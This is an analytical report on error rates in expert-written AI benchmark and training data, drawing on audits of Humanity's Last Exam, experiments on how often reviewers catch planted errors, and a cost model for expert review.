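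FutureHouse also found a presentation slide on the California pharmacy board's website that probably contributed to the confusion, since a reader could easily take it as confirming the one-hour limit. AI research tools that found the slide often repeated the official answer. A generalist with five minutes might well have done the same and become more confident in a wrong answer. A pharmacist with the chapter open could settle the matter fairly quickly. The question therefore looked hard mainly because of who was checking it, and it was probably never unsettled.

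### The organisers' reply

The organisers responded with lower figures. Before release, they recruited students from leading US universities to solve samples of the questions in full. When a student flagged an error, the organisers, the question's author and the auditors discussed it until they agreed. After a first audit, the organisers removed or revised questions with similar problems, and a second audit on a new sample gave an estimated disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set. After FutureHouse's criticism, they arranged a separate expert review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, which gave a rate of about 18%.

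The rate in that review also depended on the counting rule. It was 18% when the organisers took all the reviewers into account, but 25% when a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. The difference came from questions where an expert objected but the organisers overruled the objection after considering the other reviews. The organisers say that in several of these cases, one reviewer knew of something the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper that supported the answer.

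They consider the single-dissenter rule close to what FutureHouse did. If so, the counting rule accounts for about seven of the eleven percentage points between 18% and 29%. The other four could come from differences in the reviewers and, to some extent, the sets of questions the two groups used. Sampling error could also account for part of the gap, because FutureHouse's interval runs from 25.3% to 32.7%.

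The lower figure isn't obviously the better one. Requiring several experts to agree that an answer is wrong prevents one ignorant reviewer from rejecting a correct but obscure answer. It can also let a wrong answer through, if the only reviewer who objects is the only one who knows the subject well. For a benchmark, 18% and 25% are both reasonable estimates of slightly different things. A company buying medical demonstrations would probably do better to investigate every item in the 25% count, because teaching a model a wrong dose is worse than losing a few good examples.

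The organisers also said in the *Nature* article that some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option, and that outside reviewers may have wrongly demanded independent proof of the official answer. This might have happened with a question about what adult snakeflies eat. Its author chose nectar partly by elimination, because three of the other foods occur only in New Zealand, where the author said no snakefly has ever been found. FutureHouse looked for a published record of snakeflies feeding on nectar and found no good one. But the question asked what observers had recorded them eating, so the answer does need such a record, and elimination seems a weak defence.

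Some questions also deliberately draw on contributors' own hands-on experiments, which outsiders may be unable to find in the literature. This is a fair defence of the contributors, because an answer can be correct without being published. It is less reassuring as quality control, because reviewers have to trust the author or repeat the work, as does a data company that receives the chemist's unpublished result.

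### Sorting all 2,500 questions

Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba tried to sort the entire exam. Outside specialists first judged each question, its answer and the author's reasoning separately. Several AI models also attempted each question eight times, and internal experts then made a cautious decision. 668 questions (27%) passed without changes. Two independent teams proposed repairs for questions that looked fixable, and the internal experts chose between or combined their proposals, producing 1,143 revised questions (46%). The last 689 (28%) remained uncertain.

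The last two groups together make up 73% of the exam, but many of the revisions corrected notation or gaps in the author's reasoning and left a correct answer unchanged. In computer science, for example, 95% of the defects in the revised questions' wording were formatting that obscured the meaning.

The uncertain group is also mixed. Zhai and colleagues put a question there if resolving it would require consulting an authoritative outside reference, drawing on specialist knowledge their reviewers lacked, making an assumption that isn't standard in the field, or settling a disagreement among experts. The 689 questions therefore include some that would have taken too much work to check, some that were beyond the available reviewers and some with no settled answer, but the total isn't broken down into these types. The team did tag each question with the kind of specialist who might resolve it.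 They attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought they could judge correctness reliably, so a humanities question was less likely to leave the uncertain group, whatever its quality.

Physics shows how much the choice of reviewer matters. Zhai and colleagues marked the answers to roughly two-thirds of the physics questions that didn't pass the first stage as uncertain. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) later had physicists at Yale and elsewhere audit questions from the same exam, matching each question to someone from the right subfield. The audit covered the 98 of 202 text-only questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. The physicists assigned a definite cause to each case, and blamed the question or its official answer in 86.

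That makes at least 43% of the 202 questions flawed, counting ambiguous wording and missing assumptions as well as wrong answers. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) used a narrower test on 99 of the exam's physics questions and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. An ambiguous question may be impossible for any expert to answer as written, although its author could often fix it by adding a sentence.

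Even a careful correction can be disputed. One computer science question in *HLE-Verified* concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a second model draft tokens that the main model then accepts or rejects. The chance of accepting a token is the probability the main model gives it divided by the probability the drafting model gave it, capped at 1. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because graphics chips round numbers differently in the two roles. *HLE-Verified* changed it to exactly 1, since the two probabilities are equal in theory. The correction is right about the algorithm, but the original answer may have been right about the hardware. An engineer could easily measure the rate on a real chip, but that would not show whether the question was about the algorithm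 or the hardware.

### Why so many errors got through

These are all benchmark questions, which developers use to test models. Nobody has shown that any of the errors were deliberate. The prizes went to questions that seemed difficult, and FutureHouse suspects that because writers had to submit questions that leading models got wrong, they wrote trick questions that confused everyone, including themselves.

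Requiring questions to stump the models can turn a modest error rate into a high one, even if authors are no more careless than usual. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question goes on to reviewers. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer and that all of these stumped the models. That would be 3,500 of the 13,000 questions that reached reviewers, or 27%. This figure is only illustrative, because the true starting rate is unknown and many attempts were probably revised versions of the same question.

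Data companies often apply the same filter. Their reviewers may spend much longer than five minutes on each item, so the exam's error rates don't directly apply to their data. Their data is also private, so an outside group like FutureHouse can't check it and publish a list of mistakes. A planted error passes the filter in the same way as an accidental one, because it also makes a correct model appear to fail. The item then looks to the reviewer like a successful hard question.

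## How often qualified reviewers catch planted errors

The catch rate, d, is the chance that a reviewer who examines a wrong item notices the error. A company can't measure it on ordinary training data, because nobody can count the errors that every reviewer missed. Researchers instead plant errors, give the material to qualified reviewers, and count how many the reviewers report.

The catch rate determines how much a review improves a dataset. If a share p of the items is wrong, and a company discards every item in which a reviewer notices an error, the share that is still wrong afterwards is

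p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If 5% of items are wrong and reviewers catch 30% of the errors, review lowers the error rate only to 3.6%. If they catch 90%, it falls to 0.5%. Both figures assume that reviewers never discard a correct item. A reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate, so the share of correct items wrongly flagged (the false alarm rate) also matters. Most experiments have measured only the catch rate.

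### Bugs in ChatGPT's code

The experiment closest to a data company's situation comes from OpenAI. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into Python code that ChatGPT had written, and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. Other contractors then reviewed the altered code without seeing those descriptions. These reviewers came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and took a median of about 50 minutes per item. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, but declined only 4%.

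ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that OpenAI had trained to write critiques, reviewed the same code. Contractors who knew about the inserted bug, but not who had written each review, then judged whether the review mentioned it. Both models caught substantially more bugs than the human reviewers, although the paper gives the catch rates only in a chart. CriticGPT had an advantage because it had trained on bugs of this kind, but ChatGPT had no such training.

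McAleese and colleagues looked through the human reviews and gave three reasons for the gap, starting with the one they thought mattered most. People made fewer comments than the models. The reviewers often lacked specialised knowledge that a task required, such as knowledge of a particular Python library. Some of the bugs were also just hard to find.

The researchers found that a longer list of complaints was more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include trivial or imaginary ones, which were far rarer in the human reviews. So part of the gap probably reflects how sure people want to be before they call something a bug, rather than a lack of ability. A company could change that threshold with different instructions or pay. Missing knowledge of a library is harder to fix, and a generalist checking the enoxaparin dose has the same problem.

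In another condition, human reviewers started from a draft review by CriticGPT, often deleting its comments and less often adding their own. These teams caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. On ChatGPT's own bugs, other contractors preferred the teams' reviews to those of unaided people about 60% of the time. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) had reported a similar benefit for text summaries.

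On difficult programming-contest problems, however, critiques from an early version of the model made no significant difference. Contractors saw two solutions, only one of which passed the tests, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code.

The comparison with models is now mostly of historical interest. In *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI said it was starting to use similar models in its data labelling, but it later wrote that CriticGPT was meant for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment. The human result is less dated, since nothing suggests that contractors have become much better at reading unfamiliar code. However, it comes from short programs and bugs that people had deliberately made subtle. Human reviewers did better on ChatGPT's own bugs, but that sample was bound to be easier because it contained only bugs that a person had already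 caught.

### A second look at "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large part of ChatGPT's training data, using answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Most of these answers had nothing to do with code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor looked at the answer again with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second contractors separately rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings to 6%.

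The two percentages have different denominators, so they don't show that critiques made reviewers four times as good at finding flaws. The 24% is a share of the answers that CriticGPT had already criticised, while the 6% is a share of "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT criticised a quarter of the answers, the two methods would have found problems in the same share of the whole dataset (0.24 × 0.25 = 0.06). If it criticised nearly all of them, the critiques would have exposed about four times as many. The paper doesn't give the share that CriticGPT criticised. Some contractors may also have agreed with criticism that was wrong, which OpenAI acknowledged does happen.

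The 6% is informative even without the comparison, because second reviewers miss flaws too. If they notice 30% of serious flaws and never object without good reason, 20% of the "flawless" answers had a serious flaw (0.06 / 0.3). The true figure could be quite a bit lower, since some of the low ratings will have been differences of opinion. A model wrote these answers and people rated them, so the result applies only loosely to experts' demonstrations. Still, this is a rare published check of real training data.

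### Flawed papers sent to medical journals

In 1998, Fiona Godlee of the BMJ and two colleagues took a medical paper that the journal was about to publish, inserted eight errors, and sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who responded commented on an average of two errors, or 25%. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. If all the reviewers had been equally good and had found each error independently, only about 10% would have found none. They probably differed in skill or effort, so the result of a single review depends partly on who does it.

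The same year, William Baxt and colleagues reported on a test at the Annals of Emergency Medicine. They put ten major errors in a fictitious paper about a migraine treatment. About 200 reviewers found roughly a third of the errors on average, and about two-thirds of the reviewers didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

In a later, larger experiment at the BMJ, Schroter, Black and colleagues sent 607 reviewers the same three papers over the course of the study (*What errors do peer reviewers detect*, 2008). Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%). Some reviewers dropped out or skipped a paper, so between 418 and 522 took part each time, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about predatory publishers and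 the failings of peer review.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review that covers the BMJ trial, reports that the trial's reviewers without special training spent an average of about 109 minutes on a paper, so they weren't skimming.

In all three papers, the error reviewers noticed most often was biased randomisation, meaning that something other than chance had influenced which patients got which treatment. More than 60% of reviewers who recommended rejection pointed this out, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't. Schroter and colleagues warn that reviewers are particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context. This may be because a reader can find faulty randomisation by reading the methods closely, but needs to know the earlier research to see that a paper misrepresents it.

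This unevenness limits how much a second reviewer from the same background can add, because the second mostly finds errors that the first was also likely to find. If reviewers catch 30% of errors on average and every error is equally hard to catch, two independent reviewers will catch 51% between them. But if half of the errors have a 60% chance of being noticed and the other half have no chance, the average is still 30%, and two reviewers will catch only 42%.

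Peer review differs from checking a demonstration in two ways that affect detection rates in opposite directions. A journal reviewer is deciding whether the paper deserves publication, and after finding one fatal flaw may see little point in listing the rest, so the counts probably understate how much reviewers noticed. But a paper with eight errors gives a reviewer eight chances to become suspicious, and 84% of Godlee's reviewers found at least one. A dosing answer may contain a single wrong number, and a reviewer who misses it has no other error to prompt a closer look.

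### Security flaws

For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to look for security flaws in a small web application. None of them found all the known flaws.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave reviewers less of a hint, presenting the task as a study of code review without mentioning security. They asked 146 people, most of them professional developers, to review about 140 lines of Java code that let employees buy extra vacation days. For 80 participants, the code put text from the user straight into a database query, which is a textbook vulnerability. For the other 66, it let an employee buy a negative number of days, in which case the company would pay the employee.

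In the first review, 65% of participants found the database flaw but only 21% found the negative number. Both errors arise because the program doesn't check what the user typed, and the code on the screen was enough to find either. Developers seem to catch the database flaw more often because they have seen it many times before. The most frequent explanation from participants who caught it was that it is common and easy to notice. A single catch rate for "security flaws" would hide this difference, just as a single rate for "medical errors" could hide the difference between a well-known drug interaction and an obscure one.

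The code also contained a bug unrelated to security. About half of the participants found it, and they were no more or less likely than the others to find the vulnerability. So a reviewer who catches one kind of error won't necessarily be good at catching another. The participants were volunteers reviewing a stranger's code, and their only reward was a $5 donation to charity. They might have been more careful with a system they were responsible for.

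In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested reviewers who hadn't agreed to take part. Using false names, they sent a few deliberately flawed patches to the people who maintain Linux, the open-source operating system. The Linux Foundation's technical advisory board later concluded that the maintainers had rejected or ignored every invalid patch. This doesn't give a useful catch rate, because there were so few patches and a maintainer may ignore a patch without noticing its flaw. The researchers said they had taken care to keep flawed code from being merged, and the university's ethics board had decided that the project wasn't research on human subjects. Many maintainers disagreed, since the researchers had deceived them and taken up their time. In April 2021 a senior maintainer stopped accepting contributions from the university. The researchers apologised and withdrew their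 paper.

### Errors in clinical notes

*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues, 2024) collects 3,848 clinical texts, slightly more than half of which contain one inserted error. The error is a wrong diagnosis, next step, treatment, drug or infectious organism. Most of the texts come from medical exam questions, and the errors in them are wrong answers written into the patient's story. The others are real notes from hospitals run by the University of Washington. Medical students altered half of these so that one statement contradicted at least two other parts of the note.

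Two doctors reviewed 569 texts from the test set. They had to decide whether each one contained an error, identify the sentence and suggest a correction. The paper gives their catch rates by type of error. When these rates are weighted by how common each type is, one doctor flagged about 81% of the texts with errors and the other about 71%. However, both identified the sentence containing the error in only about 66%. In the remaining cases they either saw no problem or objected to something else.

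One of these texts describes a 50-year-old woman with fatigue, heartburn, pale skin and a fast pulse. According to the answer key, her doctor should refer her for an endoscopy, but the altered text replaces this with a stool test for blood. One reviewing doctor marked the text as correct. The other flagged it because the woman hadn't had follow-up after a cervical biopsy. That counts as flagging a wrong text, although the doctor didn't mention the inserted error. Some doctors might see the stool test as a reasonable step, so the answer key may be open to argument.

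The doctors also flagged many correct texts. Overall, they judged 80% and 72% of texts correctly. If about half of the texts they saw contained errors, as in the whole test set, they must have wrongly flagged 22% and 28% of the correct ones. A reviewer who flags about a quarter of correct texts will also flag some incorrect ones by chance, so 66% is probably a fairer catch rate than 71% or 81%.

OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, flagged about 95% of the wrong texts, far more than either doctor. But its overall accuracy was only 67%, which means it also flagged about 62% of the correct texts. Both doctors were more accurate than any of the models in the 2024 test, though models have improved a great deal since then.

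The main weakness is that only two doctors took part, and they found different things difficult. One gave the right sentence, or correctly said that there was no error, for 77% of the texts based on exam questions but 42% of the hospital notes. The other doctor's score rose from 65% on the exam texts to 71% on the notes. A third doctor could easily have produced another pattern. The paper also doesn't report how long the doctors spent on each text.

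Newer work has built on this dataset mainly to test AI models. *Medmarks (2026)*, a collection of medical benchmarks, includes it. *MedErrBench (2026)* adds more languages and annotations by clinical experts, in response to the field's heavy reliance on the dataset. Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment with lawyers, so any catch rate for legal memos would be a guess.

### How the results compare

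The table leaves out Edmundson's study and the Linux patches, which don't give a comparable average.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Time per item | Inserted errors | Catch rate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese and colleagues | Contractors with a median of five years' Python | About 50 minutes | Subtle bugs in short programs | Far below the AI models' | Bugs chosen to be difficult |
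| Godlee | 221 BMJ reviewers | Up to the reviewer | Eight in one paper | 25% | Nearly half of those invited didn't respond |
| Baxt | About 200 reviewers at an emergency medicine journal | Up to the reviewer | Ten major ones in one paper | About a third | A single fictitious paper |
| Schroter and colleagues | 418–522 BMJ reviewers per paper | About 109 minutes without training | Nine major ones per paper | 29–33% | Reviewers may stop after one fatal flaw |
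| Braz and colleagues | 146 people, mostly developers | Up to the reviewer | One vulnerability | 65% if well known, 21% if not | Volunteers reviewing unfamiliar code |
| Ben Abacha and colleagues | Two doctors | Not reported | One in about half the texts | About 66% | Only two reviewers |

The doctors' high catch rate doesn't show that doctors are better reviewers than programmers or scientists. The doctors read a short text with at most one error and knew that their task was to look for one. Journal reviewers had a long paper, many things to comment on, and no reason to suspect tampering. A data company's reviewer is somewhere in between. A drug-dosing demonstration is about as short as a clinical note, but a project in which contractors build a fictional firm with a hundred documents is more like a journal paper.

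### Experience and training

Experience and credentials predicted little about how well reviewers performed. Braz and colleagues found no significant effect of time spent as a professional developer or as a Java programmer. In Edmundson's study, more experienced reviewers weren't reliably more accurate. At the Annals of Emergency Medicine, academic rank and formal training in statistics or critical appraisal did not predict which of 306 reviewers the editors would rate highly.

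Everyone in these studies was already more or less qualified, so the results don't show that expertise is unimportant. The studies didn't test how a pharmacist would compare with a chemist at checking a drug dose, where the gap is probably large. More specific experience and habits did make a difference. In the experiment by Braz and colleagues, people who often reviewed code, and those who thought about security when writing their own, were more likely to find the vulnerability. McAleese and colleagues likewise noticed that some reviewers knew Python but not the library in question. For a company choosing reviewers, recent work on the same narrow kind of problem probably matters more than seniority.

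Short training courses haven't helped much. Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-taught package or no training, and found only slight effects on the number of errors detected. The systematic review pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training, mentoring or feedback from editors had no effect on the quality of their reports. The results varied between trials and the margin of error was wide, so a moderate benefit is still possible. The trials also measured quality by editors' ratings, which can be high for a polite, well-organised report that misses the main problem.

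These experiments tested teaching people how to review, and none tested teaching them the subject, which may have a different effect. An hour on how to spot a biased trial might do little for an experienced doctor, while an hour on kidney function could help a generalist catch the error in the enoxaparin answer.

### Time

None of these studies randomly assigned reviewers different amounts of time, which would be the obvious way to test whether time helps. Braz and colleagues found no significant relationship between how long people spent on the first review and whether they found the vulnerability. This is weak evidence that time doesn't help, because people who are struggling may take longer, which could hide any benefit of extra time. But the BMJ reviewers missed about 70% of major errors in nearly two hours, and OpenAI's contractors did badly in 50 minutes, so a generous amount of time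 doesn't guarantee a high catch rate.

More time should help reviewers most when they can use it to check the work, such as by running a program or looking up a drug label. Rereading a paragraph that contains an unfamiliar mistake is less likely to help them find it.

### Knowing that errors are present

Knowing only that they are being studied doesn't seem to help reviewers much. Godlee and her colleagues told some reviewers that they were taking part in a study and let others believe the review request was an ordinary one. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many errors they found.

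A more specific warning can help. After the first review, Braz and colleagues told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and asked those who had missed it to look again. This time, 13 of the 28 people who had missed the database flaw found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative number did. Even after the warning, 60 of the 146 participants had not found the vulnerability.

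Some of the improvement may have come from looking twice, because everyone's second look came with a warning. But 70 people had also missed the ordinary bug, and none reported it the second time. This suggests that the warning worked by directing their attention to security, though some may have seen the bug and left it out because the researchers hadn't asked for it. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues tested instructions directly and found that asking developers to focus on security made them much more likely to find a vulnerability. Adding a security checklist made no significant further difference.

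A data company that knows what kind of error to expect could ask one reviewer to check only doses and another to check only whether the cited guidelines exist. A general instruction to watch for mistakes would probably help less, and no warning will help reviewers who don't know enough to recognise the error.

In everyday work, unlike in these experiments, most items may be correct. If 50 items in a batch of 1,000 are wrong, a reviewer who flags 76% of wrong items and 25% of correct ones, as the two doctors did on average, will flag 38 wrong items and about 237 correct ones. Only about one flag in seven will be justified. After enough false alarms, a reviewer may become reluctant to flag anything. Psychologists have found that people searching images miss rare targets more often than common ones, and the same could easily happen with rare errors in text, which would make the catch rate lower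 in practice than in an experiment. Careless errors might raise it, since nobody has tried to make them subtle. A slip in arithmetic is usually easier to see than a bug that a programmer has spent time choosing.

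## What expert review costs

Reviews as long as the BMJ's are expensive, and they are hard to shorten because checking an expert's answer properly means repeating much of the work. A physicist who skips three steps of a derivation is trusting the author on those steps. A programmer has to run the code and think of inputs that the author's tests leave out. A lawyer has to open each cited case and read enough to see whether it supports the claim. A thorough check can take longer than the writing did, because the author already knew the answer when they started and the reviewer doesn't.

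Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that two numbers multiply to a third, however long it took to find them, and a pharmacist with the drug label can check the enoxaparin threshold in minutes. But expert-written data increasingly consists of long tasks with many documents, and reviewers have no similarly quick way to check those.

### Hours per item

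The time a check takes depends mostly on what it covers. For *LexPilot* (2026), a Chinese benchmark of legal advice for laypeople, students drafted 800 requests in about six minutes each. Two reviewers with master's degrees in law then each read all 800 in 15 hours, just over a minute per request, but they only had to decide whether each one contained enough information. In *MRMR* (2025), a test of how well AI systems retrieve specialist material, annotators needed 10 minutes per question and validators needed 4.

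*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Experts estimated that each of its 220 public tasks took them an average of 404 minutes to do, and they needed an average of 109 minutes to judge a model's attempt at one. At median US wages, the work costs $361 and the check costs $86. The graders compared finished documents and chose the better one. Searching for a single hidden error would probably take them longer.

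One review is also rarely enough. Each of the 1,320 tasks in the full set went through at least three human reviews, and five on average, before OpenAI accepted it. If each review had cost as much as the grading did, five would have cost $430, more than the work itself.

The most thorough check is for another expert to do the task without seeing the answer. Mercor did this for a fifth of the tasks in *APEX-Agents* (2026), its benchmark of work in banking, consulting and law. Experts who had neither written nor reviewed these 96 tasks spent 1.37 hours on each, compared with an estimated 1.70. The check revealed a minor problem in 10% of the tasks.

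| Benchmark | Date | Doing or writing one item | Checking it | What the check covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LexPilot* | October 2026 | 6 minutes, $0.70 | about 1 minute, $0.28 | Whether a request was complete |
| *MRMR* | October 2025 | 10 minutes, $1.17 | 4 minutes, $0.47 | Whether a label was right |
| GDPval | October 2025 | 404 minutes, $361 | 109 minutes, $86 | Which of several documents was better |
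| *APEX-Agents* | January 2026 | 1.70 hours (estimate) | 1.37 hours | The whole task, from scratch |

*SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) used the same kind of blind attempt for every task. Its 20 finance professionals worked more than 1,500 hours and produced 321 usable tasks out of about 400, or about 4.7 hours per task kept.

All these hours are approximate. OpenAI put the median length of GDPval's public tasks at 5 hours, while *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives 2.34 hours for the same tasks, based on annotations by the data company Snorkel AI. The paper also adds 83 newer tasks with a median of 4 hours and six reference files each, so the work reviewers have to check seems to be getting longer.

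Even having a second expert answer a question blind doesn't settle whether the original answer was right. The best-known example is GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Contractors who had doctorates or were studying for them wrote the questions, and others from the same field answered them, with bonuses for correct answers. These validators chose the official answer only 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting clear mistakes they recognised afterwards. Skilled people from other fields chose it 34% of the time, with web access and more than half an hour per question.

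If a company ran the same check on its own data and got the same result, it would have to pay somebody to settle disputes over about a third of the items, most of which would probably be correct. Open-ended work is no easier to review. Two of GDPval's graders agreed 71% of the time on whether the model or the human had done better, counting a tie as half agreement.

### What $100 buys

Rates vary so much that $100 could buy anywhere from 15 minutes to five hours of an expert's time. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compared ways of judging legal work, reported in May that annotators hired through Snorkel AI typically earned $100 to $150 an hour. On 4 December 2026, the platforms that AITraining.jobs tracks advertised median rates of $37 to $180 an hour for medicine and nursing, $20 to $141 for law, and $30 to $110 for software. In October, recruiters were looking for civil rights attorneys at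 $400 an hour. Developers pay more than these rates because the data company takes a margin.

The items also vary in price. Zhu and Kang assumed $100 for each item a person labels in their blog post from about 2025, *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. At that price, a $100 review doubles the cost of the data.

Tasks for reinforcement learning cost more. Barber and Denain gathered prices from 18 people in the industry for an Epoch AI newsletter around the start of 2026. Most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, and $20,000 was rare but possible. Exclusive rights made a deal four or five times as expensive. Developers also buy environments, which are simulated programs or websites for a model to work in. SemiAnalysis, which they cite, put the price of a website copy at about $20,000, and one interviewee mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a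 program like Slack. Because one environment can support hundreds of tasks, a mistake in it could spoil all of them, but a thorough review costs little per task.

One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts wasn't that hard, but managing them and controlling quality was hard. This is some evidence that a shortage of specialists isn't the main limit on review, at least in the fields that founder sells to.

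### An example with 10,000 demonstrations

Suppose that a developer buys 10,000 demonstrations, 20 of which contain planted errors. The 20 is invented, since nobody knows the real number. Each review costs $100, and a reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing a planted error in the demonstration under review (d = 0.4). That is somewhat better than the BMJ's reviewers did and worse than the two doctors who checked clinical notes. Reviewing everything costs $1 million, which is what Mercor pays its contractors every six hours, going by the daily figure in The Star. The developer can expect to find 8 of the 20 errors.

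Let c be the cost of one review and, for now, let p count only planted errors. The expected cost of finding one by reviewing items at random is

c / (p × d) = 100 / (0.002 × 0.4) = $125,000

Each reviewed item has a 1 in 500 chance of containing a planted error, and the reviewer has a 40% chance of noticing it, so finding one takes 1,250 reviews on average. The size of the dataset doesn't change this average. A developer that reviews only 1,000 items pays a tenth as much and finds a tenth as many errors. But if planted errors are ten times rarer, each one costs $1.25 million to find.

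Few companies would pay for review just to find planted errors, but the same review also finds careless ones. If another 500 of the demonstrations contain careless errors, and reviewers notice these at the same rate, the same $1 million finds 200 of them as well as the 8 planted errors, at about $4,800 each. If removing a careless error is worth that much, finding the planted ones costs nothing extra, although the developer probably won't know which 8 of the 208 were planted.

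False alarms raise the cost further. If reviewers wrongly flag 5% of the 9,480 correct items, and a second specialist settles each dispute for $100, that adds $47,400. At the two doctors' average rate of 25%, it adds $237,000.

### What a second and third review add

If k reviewers examine an item independently, the chance that at least one of them notices a planted error is

1 − (1 − d)ᵏ

If each reviewer independently has a 40% chance of catching a given error (d = 0.4), two reviewers are expected to catch 64% of errors and three to catch 78%. Each round of review costs another $1 million, but there are fewer errors left to find. The third reviewer is expected to find about 2.9 more errors, at $347,000 each.

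The true gain is smaller if reviewers tend to miss the same errors, as the BMJ's did. Specialists who learned from the same textbooks may also have missed the same recent change to a guideline. A clinical specialist interviewed for *Iterative Quality Control Strategies for Expert Medical Image Labeling* (Freeman, Hammel and colleagues, 2021) said, "You end up doing what you learned during training."

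The table shows what this could cost if reviewers have a 70% chance of noticing each error in one half of the planted errors and a 10% chance of noticing each error in the other half. The average chance is still 40%.

| Reviews per item | Total cost | Found if all errors are equally hard | Found if half are easy and half are hard | Cost of each extra error found in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
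| 1 | $1 million | 8.0 of 20 | 8.0 of 20 | $125,000 |
| 2 | $2 million | 12.8 | 11.0 | $333,000 |
| 3 | $3 million | 15.7 | 12.4 | $694,000 |

After three rounds of review in the second case, almost all the remaining errors are hard ones, and a fourth reviewer of the same kind would mostly miss them too. A reviewer with different training or a different way of checking might catch more of them. For the dosing questions, a company could have a doctor read the reasoning and a pharmacist compare every number with the label. If the company can find a pharmacist, this may help more than adding two more doctors.

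What each reviewer looks for also matters. GDPval reviewed each task five times. The first reviewer, a generalist, confirmed that the task met the project's requirements. The next, from the relevant occupation, judged whether it was realistic and possible to complete, and a third worked with the author to improve it. This is a sensible way to produce good tasks, but the reviews were not five separate searches for errors, so using k = 5 in the formula would greatly overstate the chance of catching a planted error.

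### When a review pays

A review is worth buying if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost. If an undetected error does harm H on average, this means

p × d × H > c

If review caught only planted errors, H would have to be more than $125,000 for review to be worth its cost. Catching careless errors as well lowers that threshold. If each of the 500 careless errors does $1,000 of harm, catching them is worth $20 per review (0.05 × 0.4 × 1,000), and a planted error has to do only $100,000 of harm to justify the rest of the cost. If each careless error does more than $5,000 of harm, review is worth its cost even if there are no planted errors.

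For reinforcement learning, a developer can estimate part of the harm in dollars. According to Barber and Denain, the company Mechanize estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 of computing on each task in training. If a broken task wastes all of this, a $100 review that catches 40% of broken tasks pays for itself when more than about 10% of tasks are broken (100 / (0.4 × 2,400)). Every estimate of the error rate in the expert-written questions of Humanity's Last Exam is above that. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argued similarly in 2025 that developers should spend at least about $500 per task, rising to a few thousand dollars within a year. Mechanize sells such tasks, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the logic seems sound.

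This kind of estimate is much less useful for demonstrations, because training on one costs very little and the harm comes later. To estimate that harm, a developer would have to know how likely the model is to learn the error, how many users will ask about the subject, how many will act on the answer, and what will happen to them. Much of the loss may also fall on a patient or client. A developer that counts only its own losses will buy less review than the patient or client would want.

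A few errors probably account for most of the total harm. In GDPval, graders rated roughly 3% of GPT-5's losses to human experts as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. If 97% of errors cost $100 each and 3% cost $1 million each, the average is about $30,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 3%, whose cost is a guess. If those errors cost $10 million each instead, the average is about $300,000. In the example, planted errors alone can't justify the review at the lower average but easily justify it at the higher one. GDPval's cost comparison leaves out catastrophic mistakes, which Patwardhan and colleagues list as a limitation.

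### Who checks the reviewers

Reviewers can also be careless, and a reviewer who approves everything is hard to spot from overall accuracy. In the example, that reviewer would be right about 94.8% of the demonstrations and catch no errors.

Freeman and colleagues describe a real case of this among people labelling medical images for Google Health. One team had mixed gold items, whose correct answers it already knew, into the ordinary work. One worker was much faster than the others and only slightly less accurate, but identified almost no cases of disease. The worker was marking nearly every image as healthy, which was usually correct because most of the images were. The team removed the worker and discarded all of that worker's labels. The other three teams in the study didn't use hidden gold items during the main work, mostly because of the difficulty and cost of obtaining them, and could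 have had a similar worker without knowing.

Gold items can measure a reviewer's catch rate only if they include wrong demonstrations, and a precise estimate takes many of them. Fifty wrong items would measure a catch rate of 40% to within about 14 percentage points and would cost $5,000 of each reviewer's time. A company with three reviewers in a small specialty might accept that, but one with hundreds who each check a few dozen items probably wouldn't.

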